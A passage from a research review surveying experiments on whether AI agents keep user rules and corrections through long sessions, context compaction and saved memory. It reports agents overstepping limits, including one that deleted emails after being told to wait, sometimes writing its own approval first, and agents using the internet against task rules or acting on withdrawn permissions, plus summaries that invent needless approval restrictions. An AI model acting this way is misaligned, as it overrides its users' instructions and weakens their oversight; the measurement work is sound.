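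That leaves the single-rule decline in *SEQUOR* to explain, since only text accumulates there. Ten turns may be too few to show it. The prepared history in *ComplexIF* also prevents models from copying their own earlier lapses. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model could satisfy every rule in at least one of eight attempts at the last reply. If length made the rules harder to follow, this filter could have removed more of the long conversations where that happened, hiding some of the effect.

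Voice agents also get worse over a conversation, though at doing the task rather than at keeping a rule. *IHBench* (2026) tests how they recover from interruptions. The odds that an agent fulfilled the task fell by about 3% per user message on average, and 24 of 26 configurations declined, all but GPT Realtime 2 and GPT Realtime 1.5. Open-weight models declined about three times as fast as closed ones. These figures compare earlier and later points in conversations, and the later points may have been harder for reasons unrelated to length.

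### One written rule, checked at every function

A coding agent may have to apply the same rule a dozen times while carrying out one request. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, measured delay by counting these repeated applications. The rule, placed in a project instructions file that Claude Code reads when a session starts, was to begin every function the agent wrote or changed with a fixed comment. A program then checked 16,050 functions from 1,650 sessions, most of them run with Claude Sonnet 4.6. At baseline, without the rule, none of 1,669 functions had the comment.

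McMillan set out to test the layout of the file. The file's length (25 to 500 lines), the rule's position in it, the use of extra files and a contradictory instruction in one of those files made no detectable difference. McMillan found the pattern in the order of the functions unexpectedly during the analysis, and asks for an independent replication before anyone relies on it.

The odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function. If that rate held throughout, an agent that complied 75% of the time on its first function would comply about 57% of the time on its fifteenth. But the decline was not steady. In the 756 sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function. Agents still added the comment to 55% of the functions after that first omission, so it did not necessarily mean that the agent had lost the rule altogether.

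The kind of code also changed as sessions went on. In a task to build an analytics dashboard, compliance in component files, which hold reusable pieces of an interface, was 98% for the first three functions, 66% for the fourth to fifteenth and 14% after that. Compliance in page and layout files stayed high throughout, and because these files made up more of the late functions, the pooled curve seems to recover near the end. In a task to add a login system, compliance in component files fell from 90% to 55%, then rose to 84%. If the agent's work determines when each probe comes, a sweep can therefore confound the age of a rule with the type of code the agent is writing. In the debug-files test, the bug in step 3 should be of the same kind at every delay.

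The slope had the same direction on a second codebase and with Claude Opus 4.6. All these sessions contained only one user message, so they provide little evidence about rules that a user gives partway through.

### Messages that arrive in the middle of a task

The timing of a correction affects how much it can still change. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from 84 tasks and supplied it later in a user message such as "By the way, I should have mentioned: the target format is CSV, not JSON." The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the same model usually needed when it had the full instructions. In two further conditions, the agent had the information from the start, which gives a ceiling, or never received it, which gives a baseline.

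The table gives some of the results as the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks with software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of code repairs.

| Benchmark and missing information | Never | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | From the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
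| MCP-Atlas, data source | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, rule or limit | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On MCP-Atlas, a message about the goal helped almost as much as full instructions if it came in the first tenth of the work, but it no longer helped by 70%. According to the paper's abstract, a message after the midpoint even leaves the agent worse off than no message. That fits the MCP-Atlas results for a missing data source, where success was 0.25 with a message at 90% and 0.33 with no message. It does not fit SWE-Bench Pro, where agents that got the message at 70% or 90% still did better than those that never got it.

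The SWE-Bench Pro figures need some caution because they rest on 18 task variants. In some variants the agent normally needs only one action, so all five messages arrive at once and the curve looks flatter than it should. The results are also noisy. In tasks where the missing information was background knowledge, agents that had it from the start succeeded less often (0.67) than agents that never got it (0.75).

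Of these, a missing rule or limit is the closest to a correction. On SWE-Bench Pro, a rule that arrived at 90% brought (0.68 − 0.56) / (0.81 − 0.56), or about half, of the benefit of knowing it from the start. This calculation has the same form as the normalised score, but it does not measure retention. A late message has little work left to influence, and the agent may have to undo earlier work. If an experimenter scores only the finished product, an agent that followed a late correction from then on can get the same score as one that ignored it. A retention test therefore has to score the work done after the correction separately from the repair of earlier work.

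### Sweeps with real corrections

No published depth sweep appears to use real corrections, where a user objects to something the agent did and the experimenter varies the delay before the agent could repeat the mistake. The replaced rules in *SEQUOR* come closest, but there the user changes the requirements without the assistant having done anything wrong. *StateWise* (2026) has a scoring method that would suit corrections. In its scripted conversations, the user adds, amends and revokes rules, and half of the conversations include an unrelated request followed by a return to the task. *StateWise* measures persistence, the share of current rules that a reply satisfies, and separately counts relapses using a list of revoked and superseded rules. However, these conversations last only four to eight turns, much less than the delay in a long coding session.

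No published depth sweep appears to cover the flagship models released since the summer of 2026. *Hy-MultiTurn* tests 22 configurations of frontier models, of which GPT-5.5 scores highest, and it scores memory for constraints separately from five other abilities. *ComplexIF* includes Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

In a sweep with real corrections, the user can correct an agent only after it makes the mistake, so agents that never leave debug files behind drop out of the sample. The experimenter could avoid this by planting the mistake in a prepared history, in which an agent has left the files and the user has complained. Each model would then take over for the filler and the probe. Every model would have the same correction at the same point, but for a mistake it had not made. The experimenter could test the models that do leave files behind to see whether they follow such a correction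 as well as one about their own mistake.

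## Before-and-after tests of context compaction

The conversations in Gamage's sweep were too short to need compaction, so the rules that models broke were still in their context. In longer work, the software replaces the context with a summary, which can leave out a correction. Measuring that effect requires comparing the same agent at the same point in the same job, with and without compaction.

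### One saved history, two continuations

A matched test of the debug-files complaint would have four steps.

1. Build the history. The agent leaves scratch files behind, the user complains, and the agent goes on to other work.
2. Save everything. The experimenter stores the full context and the state of whatever the agent is working on, such as its files or a mailbox.
3. Continue twice. One copy of the agent carries on with the full history, and the other with a summary of it.
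4. Give both copies the same probe, a bug that is hard to trace without scratch files, and compare what they leave behind.

The two copies share everything up to the save point, so any difference between them comes from compaction or from chance. Repeating each continuation shows how much is due to chance. A continuation from a history without the complaint gives the baseline, and one that repeats the complaint after the summary gives the ceiling.

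Software usually compacts a context when the window is nearly full, which leaves the uncompacted copy little room to work in. The experimenter can avoid this by forcing compaction early, for example when the window is half full.

A shorter test stops after the summary, and a person or judge model checks whether the rule is still in it. This shows whether the agent could still know the rule, but not whether it will follow it. Watching the agent's later actions shows whether it follows the rule, but only if the rule applies again.

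### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues modelled an experiment on Summer Yue's account of her inbox. They asked their agent, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, to go through 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and suggest which ones to delete. The request included the words "don't act until I tell you to". The agent had a working delete tool, and only that instruction forbade using it. A scripted user told the agent to keep going whenever it paused and never approved a deletion.

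When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarized it using OpenClaw's compaction prompt. The agent then resumed from the summary and a short message such as "Continue."

The agent deleted no emails in any session before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. When the first message after compaction repeated the instruction, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100.

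The instruction was still in the summary in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%), which is good evidence that losing the instruction contributed. However, Wang and colleagues ran the job up to compaction only 20 times, then produced the 100 sessions by continuing each saved checkpoint with five different phrases. The 25 sessions that kept the instruction therefore come from only five summaries, and the 0 deletions in 100 sessions before compaction amount to 0 in 20 runs. An agent that deleted something in one run out of ten would get through 20 runs without a deletion about 12% of the time.

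The experiment also had no control run that continued without compaction. The "before" figure covers the first 100,000 tokens of the job, and the "after" figure covers a later stretch, when the agent has a list of candidates and less left to read. An agent with its full history might have started deleting then too. The model's context window could not have held the whole inbox, so a proper control would have needed a smaller inbox or earlier compaction. Every run began with the instruction, so there is also no baseline for how often the agent deletes emails without being told to wait.

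Forgetting cannot explain the 13 sessions in which the agent deleted emails after the user had repeated the instruction to wait. In one, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step, and it eventually deleted eight emails. The summary may have led the agent to delete emails. Wang and colleagues show one summary that changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, which contradicts an instruction to wait.

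### Fifteen constraints in long histories

The same paper introduces ConPACT, a test suite that does include an uncompacted condition. It adds one of the fifteen handwritten constraints to a history of about 100,000 tokens, has a model or program compact the history, and checks both the summary and the next answer. The constraints fall into five types:

- Action, such as not sending emails on the user's behalf.
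- Information, such as never including the user's name.
- Process, such as always searching the web before answering.
- Preference, such as choosing metric units.
- Output, such as replying only in bullet points.

The filler comes from three sources. Each WildChat history joins an average of 128 ordinary chats, each Hermes Agent history contains about seven tool-using tasks, and each OpenResearcher history is one long research job with a single user message. With 50 histories per source and 15 constraints, each condition has 750 cases. Unless the experiment varies this, the constraint is in the first user message and begins with "For the rest of this session".

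A judge model, GPT-5.4, decides whether the summary still states the constraint. It agreed with a person on all 50 summaries that both labelled. To test behaviour, gpt-oss-120b answers a question with one compliant option and one non-compliant option in four contexts: the full history without the constraint, the full history with it, the summary, and the summary followed by the constraint. Effective retention, the paper's version of the normalised score, uses the full history without the constraint as the baseline and the summary followed by the constraint as the ceiling. The score doesn't use the full history with the constraint, although that is the uncompacted context to compare the summary with. The table places that context on the same scale, using the summaries that gpt-oss-120b wrote with the OpenClaw prompt. The first four columns of figures are compliance rates in percent.

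| Filler | Full history, no constraint | Full history with constraint | Summary | Summary, then constraint | Score before compaction | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hermes Agent | 46.1 | 65.1 | 60.7 | 98.4 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| OpenResearcher | 49.1 | 70.7 | 56.2 | 96.1 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| WildChat | 51.2 | 59.2 | 51.2 | 95.1 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Much of the loss happened before compaction. When the constraint was still in context but 100,000 tokens back, the model got less than half the benefit it got from reading the constraint just before the question. Compaction then removed a little more of the benefit on the Hermes Agent histories and most of what remained on the other two. Compaction therefore caused only part of the 72% loss implied by an effective retention of 0.28.

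Compaction improved compliance for two other models. Qwen3-30B-A3B complied 45.7% of the time with the full history, barely more than without the constraint, but 59.8% of the time with a summary. Gemma-4-E4B went from 39.3% to 45.8%. These models made almost no use of a constraint at the start of a long history, so a summary that mentioned it helped them follow it.

Two-option questions also seem to understate how much compaction reduces compliance. For six constraints whose violation shows up in ordinary behaviour, the researchers gave the model tools and let it answer freely. Compliance was 27.8% without the constraint, 73.4% with the full history, 31.8% with the summary and 99.7% when the constraint followed the summary. The score fell from 0.63 before compaction to 0.06 after it, compared with a fall from 0.42 to 0.11 on two-option questions about the same constraints. The free-answer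 figures exclude replies that the judge could not classify.

Very low scores mean little in either format. LLMLingua-2, which shortens text by deleting words that a small classifier rates as unimportant, kept none of the constraints but still scored up to 0.08. Shortening the context changes some answers by itself, so a summary of a history without the constraint would have been a better baseline.

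### What helps a constraint survive

Across the whole suite, Wang and colleagues report that 17% of constraints survived. This is the plain average of 24 results, from eight compaction set-ups on three kinds of filler, which range from 0% to 98%. The two set-ups that don't use a language model to summarise kept almost no constraints. GPT-5.4 mini, tested on longer histories of 220,000 tokens, kept 98% of constraints on the research histories with the OpenClaw prompt and 6.7% on the chats. Without GPT-5.4 mini, the average would be 6%.

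When gpt-oss-120b summarised Hermes Agent histories with the OpenClaw prompt, it lost more constraints from longer histories, especially constraints stated early. Of those in the first user message, 36% survived at 100,000 tokens and 59% at 50,000. With the shorter history, survival rose from 57% to 70% for constraints from the middle and was essentially unchanged for those in the last user message (80% and 81%). At 10,000 tokens, survival reached about 90%. The summaries stayed about the same length whatever the input, so more material had to fit into the same space when the history was longer. Wang and colleagues emphasise another explanation, that the request for a summary comes at the very end and the model attends best to text close to that request.

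A recent user correction should therefore be more likely to survive the first compaction than an instruction from the start of the day. By the next compaction, the correction is old, and it remains in the context only if the first summary included it.

Repeating a constraint in different messages raised survival quickly up to about ten repetitions, more than most users would make, and the gains levelled off at around 30. For gpt-oss-120b with a general-purpose prompt from Anthropic, 9.1% of plainly worded constraints survived on the Hermes Agent histories. Adding "For the rest of this session" at the start raised this to 18.5%, and also adding "This is an important constraint:" raised it to 24.1%. Corrections such as "You left debug files again" usually lack such labels, so they are closer to the plain wording. Process constraints tended to survive least, in line with the heavy losses of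 process instructions in the SWE-chat audit.

The researchers also collected 126 constraints that were already in GitHub issues, along with the records of coding agents that had worked on those issues. No compaction method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. LLMLingua-2 kept only 0.8%, yet compliance afterwards was 80.2%, compared with 83.3% for the method that kept the most. The model would probably have given many of the compliant answers even without the constraint, but there is no baseline to confirm this.

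### Storing constraints outside the summary

Software can store constraints outside the summary in case the summary drops them. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting constraint to a separate list. After compaction, the software appended the list to the summary. The list contained the constraint in 90–95% of cases, depending on the filler, and compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%.

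This works well, but the test is favourable. The constraint states its scope explicitly, and the list appears right before the question, as in the ceiling condition. The results measure how often the model caught the planted constraint, but not how many other entries it added. The procedure only adds entries, so a rule the user later withdraws would stay on the list. Real corrections would probably be harder, since the model's prompt excludes one-off corrections.

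### Rule loss in large coding agents

Open-weight models with context windows of about 140,000 tokens did most of the compaction in ConPACT. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tests larger commercial models from early 2026 in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Three of them, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, have context windows of about a million tokens, and GPT-5.3-Codex has one of 400,000. The tasks, which take hours, are writing code to reproduce research papers (PaperBench), rebuilding a program from its documentation and a copy that the agent can run but not read (ProgramBench), and improving a small language model (PostTrainBench).

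The researchers ran each task from the start instead of continuing saved histories, and varied the number of tokens at which compaction began from 160,000 to 380,000. Between the lowest and highest settings, compactions per run fell from about 15 to about two for GPT-5.4 and from about five to less than one for Claude Opus 4.6, but their task scores hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on PaperBench at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above, but its ProgramBench score stayed flat. Gemini rarely compacted, so its results show little about the effect of compaction. The evidence on scores is limited because the tests covered only three research papers and two programs, with two runs per task at each setting.

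Scores stayed steady even as the summaries lost rules. The ProgramBench instructions forbid the agent to copy the original program, use the internet, or submit anything derived from the original. In OpenCode, the summary replaces the whole history, including the first message with these rules. Although the compaction prompt includes a request for "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist", the first summary in a run omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary draws on the previous one, so an omitted rule stays lost unless the agent comes across it again.

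The models differed widely. These figures cover every compaction in the ProgramBench runs.

| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average number of rules missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

Some of the rise from the first summary to the thirtieth probably reflects which runs reach thirty summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex loses the most rules and, at low settings, compacts most often, so it tends to make up more of the late summaries. Averaging within each model would show the effect of repeated compaction more reliably.

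It is less clear whether the missing rules changed behaviour. In runs that had broken no rule before their first compaction, agents went on to break a rule that a summary had dropped in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a rule that a summary had kept in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). Chance could easily produce that gap (p = 0.33). All 26 violations involved the internet. Claude Opus 4.6 broke rules in 12 runs, but in 10 of those it had done so before any compaction.

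### Why the researchers call benchmarks compaction-friendly

The paper calls a benchmark compaction-friendly if the agent can recover most of what a summary leaves out. In all three benchmarks, the goal is fixed, no user interrupts, and the work accumulates as files. An agent that forgets which functions it has written can check the files. It can't recover a rule like "no internet access" that way, but an agent that goes online can still produce a program that passes the tests, so the score doesn't show that the rule was lost.

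The researchers compared the ordinary score with a stricter one that counts rule-breaking runs as zero. Pooled over models, the ordinary score stayed within 0.07 of each task's average however many compactions a run had. The stricter score fell from 0.03 below average in runs with no compaction to 0.28 below in runs with 32 or more. Runs with more compactions also tend to be longer, which gives an agent more time to break a rule, so compaction may not be the cause of the drop.

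Corrections are especially easy to lose in compaction. After the agent has cleaned up its debug files, for example, the workspace contains no trace of the user's complaint about them. A rule's survival also depends on where it appears in the history. Some agent software keeps the original request word for word through every compaction, which would have preserved the ProgramBench rules but not a complaint made three hours later.

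### Why the survival rates differ

Survival was 17% in ConPACT, about 69% for the first ProgramBench summary and 81% in the SWE-chat audit. The summarising model is a likely reason for the differences, and GPT-5.4 mini did far better than the small open-weight models on most of the ConPACT histories. But using a large or expensive model doesn't guarantee survival. GPT-5.3-Codex kept 9% of the ProgramBench rules per summary, GPT-5.4 kept 41% and Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83%, when the results are converted to the same measure.

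The prompts also differ. Anthropic's general prompt, which ConPACT used for most models, calls for "the state, next steps, learnings etc." and doesn't mention constraints. Adding a sentence that requested every lasting user constraint raised constraint survival on the WildChat histories from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The summaries still left out most constraints.

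The largest difference may be in the constraints. ConPACT's constraints are unrelated to the surrounding work. A demand for metric units in the first of 128 unrelated chats looks like a detail of that chat, so a summariser might understandably omit it. The SWE-chat constraints came from the work itself. More than a third described features to build, and some came shortly before the compaction. The judges also applied different standards. ConPACT's judge had to find the constraint stated as an instruction, while the SWE-chat judge accepted a summary that "clearly implies" it.

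These studies differ so much that a survival rate from one doesn't predict the rate in another setting. Comparisons within a study are more useful, such as early against late constraints or one prompt against another.

### Summaries that change a rule

A judge that only marks a rule as present or absent can miss when a summary mentions the rule but alters it. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, looked at what summaries got wrong in failed runs. Their agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, used OpenClaw's compaction method and attempted 90 tasks three times each in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for things like messages and notes.

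They traced each of 35 failures to the action that caused it. In 29, that action carried out an entry in the summary. In 15 of these, the entry had changed the meaning of the task. One user had asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary listed this as sending the friend the list of movies, and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including ones the friend had not asked for. In five other runs, the summary listed something to deliver that the task did not call for, such as a report of the result, and the agent submitted it as an answer.

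In this set-up, the original request stays in the context through every compaction, so the agent still had the user's exact words when it acted on the summary's version. The same might happen to a correction, even if the software preserved it perfectly. "Clean them before stopping" could become "delete the log files" in the summary, and the agent might then remove a log that the user needs.

The 35 failures come from only 10 task scenarios, and some repeat the same pattern. The analysis starts from failures, so it does not show how often an altered entry did no harm. The same model's results on a different set of AppWorld tasks give an idea of compaction's overall effect. It succeeded 84.1% of the time without compaction and 76.8% with it.

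Min and Chen then built a filter that deletes summary entries with no source in the apps' outputs or the previous summary. It raised the share of tasks the agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%, depending on the model and benchmark. A version for user corrections would also have to count the user's messages as a source. Otherwise it might delete a correction because no app had produced it.

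### Rules that nobody gave

Summaries can also contain permissions or restrictions that have no basis in the history. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) measured how often this happens in simulated office and coding tasks where a ledger records which actions the agent may take and which need approval. In one set of new tasks, 1.2% of the summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b included a restriction that was not in the ledger. False permissions appeared in 0.1% and 1.3% of the summaries, respectively. Two AI readers confirmed each case, but they read only summaries that a rule-based program had flagged, so the true rates could be higher.

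Chu tested whether such sentences matter using a careful version of the matched design. The experiment restores the environment to its state at compaction and reruns the next agent four times per condition. One condition keeps the summary as written, and another replaces the false sentence with neutral filler. A third replaces an unrelated sentence instead, to show the effect of editing itself. Other conditions correct the false sentence or supply the full history.

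The tests of false restrictions measured whether the agent asked for confirmation at least once. In the test whose analysis Chu had fixed in advance, it asked in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and in 119 with the false sentence removed, a difference that chance could explain. It asked in only 51 runs with the full history and 43 with the sentence corrected. In most of these cases, the agent had earlier asked to act on the wrong target, such as the wrong document, and the system had refused. The summary misstated that refusal as a general need for approval. Removing the false sentence apparently made little difference because the next agent still did not know which target it could use.

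False permissions are rarer but more dangerous. In 18 of 42 cases from new tasks, someone had given an approval and then withdrawn it before the summary, much like a user correcting an agent. One summary included a colleague's approval to rename a folder once a maintenance window opened, although he had since withdrawn it. The next agent renamed the folder in two of four runs, and in none when filler replaced that sentence. Across two sets of reruns, agents took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs with the false permission, 7 without it and none with the full history. Chu pooled these sets after seeing the results. A later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 of 48 runs to 11.

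Many of the invented restrictions began before the summary. In 46 of 64 cases from the development tasks, the agent's earlier reasoning had already linked the action with approval, often as a guess. The system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever set up the agent) contained the sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with one requiring approval only for actions named in the rules or the request, and on new tasks the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%.

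These models are small, and their successors saw only the system prompt and the summary, not the user's original request. Chu also cites OpenAI reports of similar behaviour in its own models during training, including a case where an agent obeyed task restrictions its predecessor had made up.

### Sampling the next action around each compaction

The tests above check for particular rules. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much compaction changes an agent's next step, whatever that step is. It also uses AppWorld, with the open-weight model MiniMax-M3 as both agent and summariser.

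At each decision after a compaction, they had the model propose its next action 24 times in each of four contexts, without carrying any of them out. The contexts were the full history, the previous summary plus the newer interactions word for word, the updated summary, and the previous summary without the newer interactions. They compared the proposals in each of the last three contexts with those from the full history using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in how often the model chooses each action. For example, if an agent picks A 70% of the time and B 30% with the full history, but picks each half the time with a summary, the distance is 0.2.

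After adjustment for random variation between samples, the distance was 0.149 with the newer interactions word for word, 0.233 with the updated summary and 0.289 with neither. The summary thus preserved about 40% of the newer interactions' influence ((0.289 − 0.233) / (0.289 − 0.149)). A user correction from a few minutes earlier would be among these interactions, although none of the AppWorld tasks contains one.

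They also let the agent continue for up to five actions from 590 compaction points, using either the text from just before the compaction or the new summary. They ran each version several times, for 4,640 runs in total, and both versions started from the same state of the apps. On the first action, the apps rejected about 11 more attempts per 100 runs with the summary than with the earlier text. From the second action on, the agent also repeated more of its earlier calls when it had the summary.

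Compaction also made it harder for the agent to recognise that it had finished. At the last decision of a job, the model ended the run in 66.6% of samples with the full history and 44.6% with a summary of about 2,000 tokens. Discarding old text and keeping the latest exchanges word for word gave 77.2%. This method does well partly because an AppWorld agent can look up old information again. An agent can't do this with something a user said once.

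### Does a corrected mistake come back?

None of these experiments tests whether an agent repeats a specific mistake after a user has corrected it and the history has been compacted. Min and colleagues come closest by measuring repeated and rejected actions. But a repeated action may have been correct the first time, a rejected action may not have failed before, and no user objected to either. In the inbox experiment, ConPACT and ProgramBench, the agent receives the rules before it makes any mistake.

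A compaction summary may record a correction the agent has already acted on as a completed task, without preserving it as an instruction for later work. For example, if a user complains about debug files and the agent deletes them, the summary might say "removed scratch files at the user's request". A judge could accept that as a mention of the complaint, but an agent reading it would learn only that the files had been removed, not what to do next time.

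A direct test would use the matched design with a history that contains the mistake, the complaint and the repair, followed by a task that invites the same mistake. It would need more separate histories than the inbox experiment had. Detecting a drop in compliance from 80% with the full history to 60% after compaction takes about 80 independent runs per condition, for the usual 80% power at the 5% significance level. Five continuations from each of 20 checkpoints provide less information than that, because continuations that share a summary also share its omissions.

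## Tests that freeze memory and set a new task

A correction reaches a new session only if the agent or its software has saved it. The usual test of this has two phases. In the learning phase, an agent works through a set of tasks while a user corrects it, and its memory system saves whatever it is designed to save. The experimenter then freezes the memory, so the agent can read it but nothing can change it. In the test phase, the agent does new tasks in fresh sessions, and nobody corrects it.

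For the complaint about debug files, the learning phase might be a dozen bug fixes during which the user objects to leftover files. The test would be to fix a different bug in a session that contains neither the complaint nor any of the earlier work.

### Reasons for freezing the memory and changing the task

Freezing memory keeps new learning out of the score. If the user kept correcting the agent during the test, an agent that had forgotten a correction would hear it again on the first task, follow it on the rest and finish with a high average. Freezing also means that every test task starts from the same memory, so the experimenter can change what the agent sees while keeping everything else fixed. *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 20 new tasks several times with memory frozen, showing the agent none of its saved memory, one part of it, all of it, another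 user's memory, or an explicit statement of the user's preferences. The runs with no memory give a baseline, and the runs with stated preferences give a ceiling. The runs with another user's memory show whether the agent benefits from this user's preferences or from having notes of any kind.

The drawback of freezing memory is that real memories keep growing, and later notes can crowd out or contradict a correction. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) covers part of this by adding two phases after the first test. The simulated users' preferences change and the agent learns from feedback again, then a second test checks whether it follows the new preferences.

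The test task has to differ from the corrected one. If the task repeats, the agent can copy its repaired output, and a memory system that searches for similar past tasks will easily find the right note. *COUNTERMEM* (2026), which tests a memory of corrected errors, reports a success score of 67.4 in the original environment and 52.6 in a new one, although the new environment may also have been harder. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent acted on 64% of saved facts about its user in tasks similar to earlier ones and 53% in different tasks. With only three histories, that gap is too small to distinguish from chance.

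*After the Fix* (2026) compares the memory of a run that the agent repaired with two useful baselines: the memory of the same run before the repair, and a fresh start. Suppose an agent remembers a session in which it left debug files everywhere, and imitates it. Adding the user's complaint to that memory might only bring the agent back to how it would behave with no memory, but the correction would look very effective if compared only with the uncorrected memory.

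### TellOnce and its main evaluation

Zhou and colleagues used a frozen-memory test to evaluate TellOnce, software they built to turn corrections into rules for an existing agent. Whenever the user sends a message, a language model decides whether it might contain a correction. Further calls identify what the user objects to, whether the requirement should outlast the current task, and which tasks it covers. The software compares the result with its existing rules, so a repeated complaint can revise an old rule instead of adding a new one.

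TellOnce then tries to prepare a check for each rule. A short program can check a word limit, but the debug-files rule would need a language model to inspect the final workspace. In later sessions, a model selects the rules that apply and places them in the agent's context. The checks can block an action, comment on a file the agent has written, or send a reply back for revision before the user sees it. In the main evaluation, the agent could revise its work up to three times per user message.

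That evaluation used ClawArena and the group travel-planning tasks from MemoryArena. ClawArena gives the agent a workspace and a long series of questions and small jobs, and updates the files along the way. Agents learned on 8 ClawArena scenarios and 30 travel tasks, then took the test on 16 other scenarios and 60 other travel tasks. Zhou and colleagues assigned whole scenarios to either learning or testing, so no agent learned from the first half of a job and took the test on the second half.

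A simulator played three users, each with a hidden profile of preferences about how the agent should work, including conditions and exceptions. The simulator could object at most once to each answer. In the test phase, a judge model marked an answer as a violation if it broke at least one applicable preference. The table gives violation rates in percent, averaged over the three users. Mem0 is a general system that extracts information from conversations and retrieves it later. PGMem links memories in a graph built around the user.

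| Model and benchmark | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 39.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, MemoryArena | 56.5 | 53.6 | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, MemoryArena | 56.2 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 12.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MemoryArena | 37.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 14.5 |

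TellOnce had the lowest rate in all six settings. A fourth memory system, Zoro, made little difference in any setting. The gap between TellOnce and PGMem ranges from 3.0 to 42.3 points, and the smallest gap is well within the variation between users.

Task scores hardly changed. TellOnce scored within about 1.6 points of the best other method in every setting, so following the preferences did little harm to the agents' work. A benchmark that scored only the finished task would have missed almost all of the corrections' effect.

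The violation rates include all 474 ClawArena questions and 415 travel questions, and an answer counts as free of violations if no preference applied or the judge could not decide. This matters little on ClawArena, where agents without memory broke a preference on nearly every question, so a preference must have applied to nearly all of them. On the travel tasks, the 43% of answers without a violation in the first MemoryArena row could be cases where no preference applied or where Luna did the right thing by default. If TellOnce's violations all fell among the other 57%, its rate on those questions would be 13.6 / 56.5, or about 24%.

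The measure is also all or nothing for each answer, so an agent that learned three of a user's four preferences but always broke the fourth would score the same as one that learned nothing. The test has no ceiling condition that gives the agent the user's true preferences, so the results don't show how much of Haiku's 68.8% would remain with perfect recall.

Zhou and colleagues also gave the agents the rules TellOnce had learned as plain text, without any checks. With only the relevant rules in the context, Haiku still broke a preference on 84.7% of ClawArena questions, close to its 88.1% with PGMem. Luna's rate was 49.8%. The full TellOnce system had lowered Luna's rate by 65 points compared with no memory. The text alone accounted for about 50 of those points, and the checks and revisions for the other 15. On the travel tasks, the checks and revisions improved results by less than three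 points for any model.

Those 15 points need more caution than the rest because GPT-6 Luna, a newer model than the ones doing the tasks, both ran TellOnce's checks and judged the final answers. It judged without knowing which method had produced an answer or what the checks had found. But an answer that the agent has revised until a model accepts it has an advantage when the same model judges it.

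The learning phase was easier than real use in one respect. When feedback mixed a lasting preference with a remark about the current task, the experimenters passed only the sentences about the preference to the memory systems, which removed much of the work of judging whether a correction should last. The 8 learning scenarios also contain 240 questions, so a user could correct an agent up to 240 times and probably repeated the same preferences. The results therefore measure retention after many corrections, an easier test than the name TellOnce suggests.

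### Feedback about the work itself

Zhou and colleagues also tested corrections that concern the quality of the work more than personal taste. SWE-Together consists of coding tasks in which a simulated user supplies information and points out problems as the agent works. TellOnce learned from 60 tasks, and the agent then did 49 others with the memory frozen. The simulated user kept giving feedback during each test task, so the cleanest measure is the first version the agent delivered, before the user commented on it.

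First-delivery scores rose from 36.4 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 37.0 to 38.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gains at the end of the conversation were 0.6 points for Luna and 5.4 for Sol, but by then both versions of the agent had received new feedback. The first-delivery gains, both under two points, are small next to the changes in preference violations. Advice about one bug probably helps little with the next, while a preference about how to report results can apply every time. The comparison includes no other memory system, so it can't show whether the improvement came from compiling the feedback into rules.

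### A correction about one company, a test on another

Vahdat and Vaezipoor's DC-Bench applies the same idea on a smaller scale. It has 71 short scenarios, each of which starts with its own empty memory. The researchers correct an agent's work on one company, Acme, then ask it about another, Beta.

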